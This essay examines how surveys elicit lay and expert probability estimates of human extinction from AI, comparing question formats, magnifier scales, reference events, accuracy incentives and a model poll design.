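A person who answers 0% and then "totally sure" is probably sure that humanity will survive the next 50 years, not that 0% is more accurate than 0.1%. Median confidence fell from 80 to 57 as the share of zeros fell from 34% to 7%. That fits this interpretation, but it would also fit ordinary caution about the distant future.

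Half of the questionnaires asked about humans "going extinct" and half about humans "being wiped out". The second phrase is more violent, so people who are mainly expressing fear should give higher numbers in response to it. The answers to the two versions did not differ significantly. The survey could have missed a small effect, since each group had about 200 people, but the result does not support the idea that the typical answer mainly expresses fear.

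Participants also rated, from 0 to 10, how much priority the government gives to preventing human extinction and how much it should give. The medians were 2.5 and 6.2. People who gave higher estimates of extinction tended to want the government to give it higher priority, but the correlations were only 0.18 or 0.19. Random error in both answers would make the observed correlation weaker than the true one. Zaller and Feldman note that error typically makes up half or more of the variation in answers to attitude questions. If it made up half of the variation in each answer here, an observed correlation of 0.19 would correspond to a true one of about 0.38 (0.19 divided by 0.5), which is still moderate.

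The weak link between the two answers is some evidence against the expressive reading, because they should rise and fall together if both are ways of saying "I am worried". It does not count strongly against the belief reading, because people with very different probabilities can reasonably want the same policy. Before the Harvard book talk, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, while 43% put the probability below 40%. At least 36% of the audience therefore did both.

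The most direct test would be to ask the same lay respondents the same question about extinction from AI months apart, but no published study appears to have done this. The closest substitute is the Harvard survey, in which participants answered the same question twice, about an hour apart. Kestin and Soares report that 54 of the 89 participants chose the same range again, 29 chose a higher one and 6 chose a lower one. If random changes go up as often as down, at most about 12 people changed their answers at random, and the event changed the answers of at least 23. But many participants would have remembered their first answer, so the survey probably understates how much people's estimates vary from month to month.

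### A belief without a number

The four readings share the assumption that a person either has a probability in mind or has no belief at all. Philosophers have long questioned this assumption. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes argued that some probabilities have no numerical value, and that people can compare some of them but not others.

Suppose a respondent is sure that extinction from AI is less likely than a coin landing heads four times in a row (1 in 16) and more likely than it landing heads thirty times in a row (about 1 in a billion), but has no view between those limits. They can't say whether extinction is more likely than drawing the one black ball from a bag of 50, and they still can't say after another ball is added to the bag. If they believed the probability was exactly 2%, the extra ball would settle the question, because extinction would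 then be slightly more likely than drawing the one black ball from 51.

Philosophers call this an imprecise degree of belief, and often represent it as a range or set of probabilities. This person's range includes both 2% and 1 in 30 million, so they could give the first answer in one question format and the second in another without changing their mind or misreporting their belief. They have no single number to report, and the format affects which part of the range their answer comes from.

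One objection is that bets can reveal a precise probability for anyone, because a person must accept or refuse each bet and their probability is the point at which they switch. But the forced choice may create that point, just as a blank box on a form may create an answer of 10%. A more serious objection is that almost any answer could fit a range this wide. Even so, the person should never give a number outside the range, and should make the same firm comparisons in every format. The graduates' medians meet the second condition to some extent, because extinction from all causes was rated more likely than extinction from AI in both formats.

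Experts can hold such beliefs too. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has refused to put a number on extinction from AI, but has said that it is less likely than extinction from an asteroid. His opinion is definite, but a survey that required a percentage would record it badly. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller makes a related point about politics. He writes that his earlier theory understated the force of opinions that citizens may be unable to put into words for a survey.

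The lowest answers seem best explained as imprecise beliefs. In the 2018 survey, 32% of participants gave extinction within a century a chance of 0% or 1%. Most of them probably believe that it is very unlikely and would say so in any format, but the exact figure they gave depends largely on the questionnaire. Answers such as 5%, 10% and 20% look more like the constructed answers that Zaller and Feldman describe. People who had hardly considered the subject chose a number that seemed reasonable for the period in question, and they might have chosen another if they had been given different options or asked another question first.

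The 13% who put the chance of extinction within a century at 50% or more are harder to classify. They may include careless respondents, people who meant "I do not know", people expressing despair about the world and people who sincerely expect extinction. The stable-belief reading fits best for people who had already thought about the matter. Of the 32 people at the Harvard talk who had already heard a great deal about extinction from AI, 24 chose the same range before and after an hour of arguments, compared with 6 of the 15 who had heard only a little.

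## Ways of asking about very small probabilities

If someone thinks the probability of extinction could be anywhere from one in a thousand to one in a billion, no questionnaire can get an exact figure from them. A good one could still show how wide the range is without pushing the answer towards either end. Researchers have suggested several ways of doing this, but it is hard to tell which works best because nobody can score answers about extinction for accuracy.

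### Tests on known frequencies

In an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger proposes testing each method on rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning or falling fridges. Researchers can randomly assign people to different formats, ask everyone about the same events and see which group's estimates come closest to the recorded frequencies.

Researchers usually score forecasts by their squared distance from the outcome, but errors this close to zero barely change that score. On a scale from 0 to 1, someone who gives a 1-in-50,000 event a 1% chance scores on average only 0.0001 worse than someone who gives the exact frequency. A more useful measure is log₁₀(answer ÷ true frequency), which is +1 for an answer ten times too high and −1 for one ten times too low. Its average shows whether a question format pushes answers up or down, and its average ignoring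 sign shows how far off people typically are. Answers of zero have no logarithm, so researchers would have to count them separately.

The true figure for deaths from bee and wasp stings is about 1 in 50,000. Rodriguez first guessed under 1 in a million, an error of −1.3 or worse in log10 units. After seeing the figure for lightning, Rodriguez guessed 1 in 70,000, an error of only −0.15.

One improved guess doesn't show that the method works. The lightning figure, 1 in 300,000, happened to be within a factor of six of the right answer, so moving towards it was bound to help. If Karger had asked about an event with a chance of 1 in 100 million, the same hint could have made a good first guess worse.

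Even a method that worked for dozens of such events might not work for extinction. Karger compares the two because Rodriguez had known neither the odds of death by lightning nor those of extinction from AI, but accepts that only lightning has a past rate to learn from. To connect them, Karger proposes a series of increasingly uncertain questions, such as the chance that lightning will kill a random person 50 years from now. Past deaths are still relevant to that question, but so are guesses about future technology. If a format's advantage disappeared as the questions became more uncertain, there would be little reason to expect that format to help with extinction.

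Simulated worlds could also help people judge very small probabilities, because researchers know the true odds of events in a program they wrote. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) recommend using them to practise judging probabilities below 1% in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, says the Forecasting Research Institute intends to test top forecasters in such worlds, and to check whether their judgements of tiny probabilities contradict one another.

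Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) are more sceptical, arguing in *The Probability Conflation* that expert judgement fails to reflect extreme risks. They also argue that forecasting tournaments are incompatible with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest events in a record. Deaths from stings vary little from year to year, while one pandemic can kill more people than decades of smaller ones, so success in estimating the risk from stings may be little guide to estimating the risk from pandemics. But extreme value theory can't replace judgement about human extinction, because it needs past extremes to work from.

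### Reference events and comparisons

Karger expects people to give better estimates when they see a list of reference events from across the whole range of probabilities, because daily life rarely involves anything as unlikely as 1 in 10,000. The main evidence against such lists is that some respondents just chose the lowest probability listed. Researchers can measure this by randomly assigning people to lists with different lowest probabilities.

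Seeing small numbers may also lower people's answers for reasons unrelated to evidence. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, examined the finding that people judge an outcome less likely after learning the probability of each path to it. For example, ten mutually exclusive paths with a 5% chance each add up to 50%, but a reader who sees ten 5s may give a much lower number. They reanalysed the original experiments and found that a small group with extremely low answers had produced much of the effect. A lower average after a reference list could likewise come from a few people, so researchers need to look at the whole spread of answers.

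People can compare two risks without having to produce a number. Morris suggests asking whether a risk is higher or lower than a reference value, such as the chance of being struck by lightning. Psychologists use this method to study perception. With nine reference chances from 1 in 10 to 1 in a billion, each ten times smaller than the last, four well-chosen comparisons are enough to place any risk between two neighbouring values. Respondents could also answer "I can't say", which would show where their belief becomes vague.

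The comparisons help only if people have some idea of the reference risk, such as how often lightning kills. Lottery draws avoid that problem because their odds are known, but a one-in-a-billion lottery may be no easier to imagine than the number itself. The starting point could also anchor people's answers, so it should vary at random between respondents. No published study appears to have tried this method on extinction from AI.

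### Order of magnitude first

In a comment on Morris's post, Stan Pinsent suggested asking people to choose an order of magnitude, such as "between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000", and then narrow it down. This method doesn't require them to know anything about lightning.

The closest evidence is in *Assessing small nonzero perceptions of chance* (Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Maurer, 2011), which asked people to mark their chance of catching swine flu, and of dying if they caught it, on a line from 0 to 100%. Anyone who answered between 0 and 1% then got a second question with more options in that range. With the second question, fewer people answered zero, and the revised answers better predicted attitudes and self-reported behaviour. So some of the zeros had been small probabilities rounded down, and the extra detail carried some information.

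However, the second question went only to people who had already answered 1% or less, so someone who had chosen 5% to mean "very unlikely" could not give a more precise answer. Asking people to choose an order of magnitude first would avoid this, but the list of options could suggest an answer, as reference events do.

### Magnified scales

In 2000, Woloshin and colleagues introduced a scale with a "magnifying glass" that spreads out the part from 0 to 1% logarithmically. They tested it on 207 people, about half of them veterans and their relatives and the rest university staff and students. Participants estimated the chances of six events on this scale, on two ordinary lines, and in the one-in-X format, then again about two weeks later.

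The median estimate of the chance of having sextuplets was about 1 in 100 on an ordinary line and 1 in 100,000 on the magnified scale. The scale therefore lowered the median by a factor of about 1,000 without any list of rare events. This makes it more plausible that the format contributed a lot to the fall in the graduates' estimates of extinction, though the small numbers marked on the scale may have acted as hints. The magnified scale was about as reliable as the ordinary lines, with a correlation of 0.55 between the two sessions.

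The one-in-X format did worst on every criterion. People found it very difficult to use, and their answers matched their own rankings of the six events less closely and changed more between sessions. This is another reason not to treat the graduates' 1 in 30 million as a correction of their 2%.

Woloshin and colleagues found that the magnifier left estimates of likely events, such as catching a cold, unchanged. But *Comparing the Standard Rating Scale and the Magnifier Scale* (Gurmankin, Helweg-Larsen and colleagues, 2005) found that, among 463 students, the magnifier lowered estimates of both likely and unlikely events, unless the students had received numerical information about the risks. The magnifier also lowered estimates of heart attack and stroke among patients with high blood pressure, for whom both are fairly likely. Gurmankin and colleagues advise against using the scale for high-probability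 events. That advice is hard to follow for extinction from AI, because people disagree about whether its probability is high or low.

A simpler version prints a fixed set of options. *Bayesian reasoning in residents' preliminary diagnoses* asked doctors in training to estimate how common various illnesses were by choosing from 21 percentages between 0.01% and 15%, with the part below 1% magnified. The small percentages were also written as fractions, with "1 in 10,000" beside 0.01%, so the doctors didn't have to convert between the two forms. A question about extinction would need much smaller options. Some people may also prefer an ordinary line. In the Dutch survey by Bruine de Bruin and Carman, visual scales reduced the surplus of 50% answers, and respondents at every level of numeracy liked the ordinary line best.

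### Consistency checks and "don't know"

A survey program can show respondents what their answers imply and let them revise those answers. In Pinsent's example, a respondent gives a 1% chance of extinction from biological causes and a 0.8% chance from natural pandemics. The program would then show that these answers make natural pandemics 80% of the biological risk. A similar check could have shown the tournament's graduates that their expected number of future births did not fit their expected date of extinction.

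Consistent answers can still be inaccurate. A respondent who gives a 5% chance of extinction from AI and a 3% chance from all causes together can fix the contradiction by lowering the first number or raising the second, and may change whichever appeared last on the screen. Researchers should therefore keep both the original and the revised answers.

A "don't know" follow-up question doesn't change the numbers, but it helps readers decide how seriously to take them. The Health and Retirement Study asked such a question only of people who had answered 50%. Any other answer may also be a guess, so surveys should ask everyone the follow-up.

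### The Atanasov experiment

A large experiment led by Pavel Atanasov, a forecasting researcher who works with the institute, should eventually allow a direct comparison of such methods. It tests both accuracy and calibration at low and middling probabilities. In the interview, published in September 2024, Karger told Rodriguez that some ways of asking seemed to produce more accurate forecasts of unlikely events. But the team had collected forecasts from only a few hundred people, and he did not know whether the result would hold up. No findings appear to have been published by December 2026, so it is still unclear which methods did better or by how much.

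*The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) compared two question formats. The study had 1,147 people answer some of the same questions in both formats, several surveys apart. In the first format, they gave the probability that a quantity would fall below a stated value, and in the second, they gave the value that it had a stated chance of falling below. A question about extinction in the second format would ask for the year by which its chance reaches 1%, but the study did not cover rare events.

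### Rewards for accuracy

People may also give poor estimates because they have no reason to try harder. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Reciprocal Scoring* with 1,479 people recruited through Prolific, of whom 1,284 remained after exclusions. In early June 2021, participants forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. Everyone received $5, and five people in each of three groups could win another $100.

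In one group, prizes went to members chosen at random, so accuracy didn't affect anyone's chance of winning. In another, they went to the members whose forecasts came closest to what happened. In the third, they went to the members whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. The scores in the table measure errors relative to the average in the random-prize group, and lower scores mean smaller errors.

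| Group | People | Score for best guesses (median) | Score for full range of forecasts (median) | Minutes spent (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random prize | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Prize for accuracy | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Prize for predicting superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

For best guesses, both kinds of reward closed about a third of the gap between the random-prize group and the superforecasters, with no significant difference between the two. For the full range of forecasts, rewarding accuracy worked slightly better. The result is encouraging for questions about 2100, because rewards based on a panel's forecasts don't have to wait for the outcome. But none of the ten questions concerned a rare event, and 72 people were excluded for giving logically impossible answers to at least two of them.

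The trouble with rewarding people for predicting superforecasters is that they also earn money for predicting the superforecasters' mistakes. In the researchers' model, a person cares about being right, with weight α, and about matching the others, with weight π. If T is the person's own estimate and F is the forecast they expect from the others, their best answer is

(αT + πF) / (α + π)

When everyone's information is unbiased, T and F are equal and the person reports their own estimate. But suppose a lay respondent believes the chance of extinction from AI is 5%, expects superforecasters to say 0.4%, and cares three times as much about matching them as about being right. The respondent's best answer is then (5 + 3 × 0.4) / 4, or about 1.6%, which neither the respondent nor the superforecasters believe.

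The researchers expect this problem to fade when the panel has a strong record, because respondents then no longer gain by betting on its bias. But the superforecasters underestimated progress in AI, so their record is less reassuring for extinction from AI. Respondents could also look up the published estimate of 0.38% and win the prize without thinking about AI.

In a second study of this system, accomplished forecasters predicted one another's estimates of how COVID-19 policies would affect deaths. Of the 19 who completed a survey afterwards, 7 said they had sometimes not reported their exact beliefs, though their answers differed from those beliefs by only about 15% on average. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend treating such scores as imperfect substitutes for real outcomes. The method has a more basic drawback for polls of public beliefs, because it rewards people for reporting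 what they think somebody else believes.

### A model poll question

A poll could combine several of these methods by assigning 3,000 adults at random to three versions of the same question, with 1,000 people in each:

"How likely is it that AI will cause human extinction by the end of 2100? Extinction means that nobody is left alive. A disaster that kills 99.9% of people would leave about 8 million survivors and does not count."

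The last sentence addresses a suspicion, raised by another commenter on Morris's post, that many forecasters are really thinking of disasters that kill 99% to 99.99% of humanity. The poll would then proceed as follows:

1. One group types a percentage, with decimals allowed. Another chooses from a ladder of ranges that get ten times smaller at each step, ending at "less than 1 in 1,000, but possible". The last group's ladder continues down to "less than 1 in a billion, but possible". Both ladders show each range as a percentage and as a fraction, and all three versions offer "impossible" and "I have no idea".
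2. Everyone who gives an answer says whether it is an estimate or mostly a guess.
3. Respondents use the same format to estimate the lifetime chances of dying in a car accident (about 1 in 100) and of being killed by lightning (about 1 in 300,000). These questions come after the one about AI so that they can't influence it.
4. The program shows each person their answers in order of likelihood and lets them make changes, keeping both sets.
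5. A month later, some of the respondents answer again in a different version.

The pollster should publish the results of all three versions side by side. The figures in this table are invented.

| Result | Percentage box | Short ladder | Long ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median for extinction from AI | 4% | 0.1–1% | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Share answering below 1% | 36% | 58% | 61% |
| Share calling their answer a guess | 55% | 52% | 54% |
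| Median for death by lightning | 1% | Less than 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |

From these results, a reader could conclude that about six in ten people put the chance below 1% when the form makes it easy to say so. That share is the same on both ladders, to within sampling error. The reader could not conclude that the typical person thinks the chance is about 1 in 50,000, because that median depends on how far down the ladder goes. The 4% would also be suspect, since people using the same box overestimated deaths from lightning by a factor of 3,000. But if the median for AI had stayed between 1% and 10% in all three versions while the lightning estimates fell, the 4% would be much stronger evidence of what people believe.
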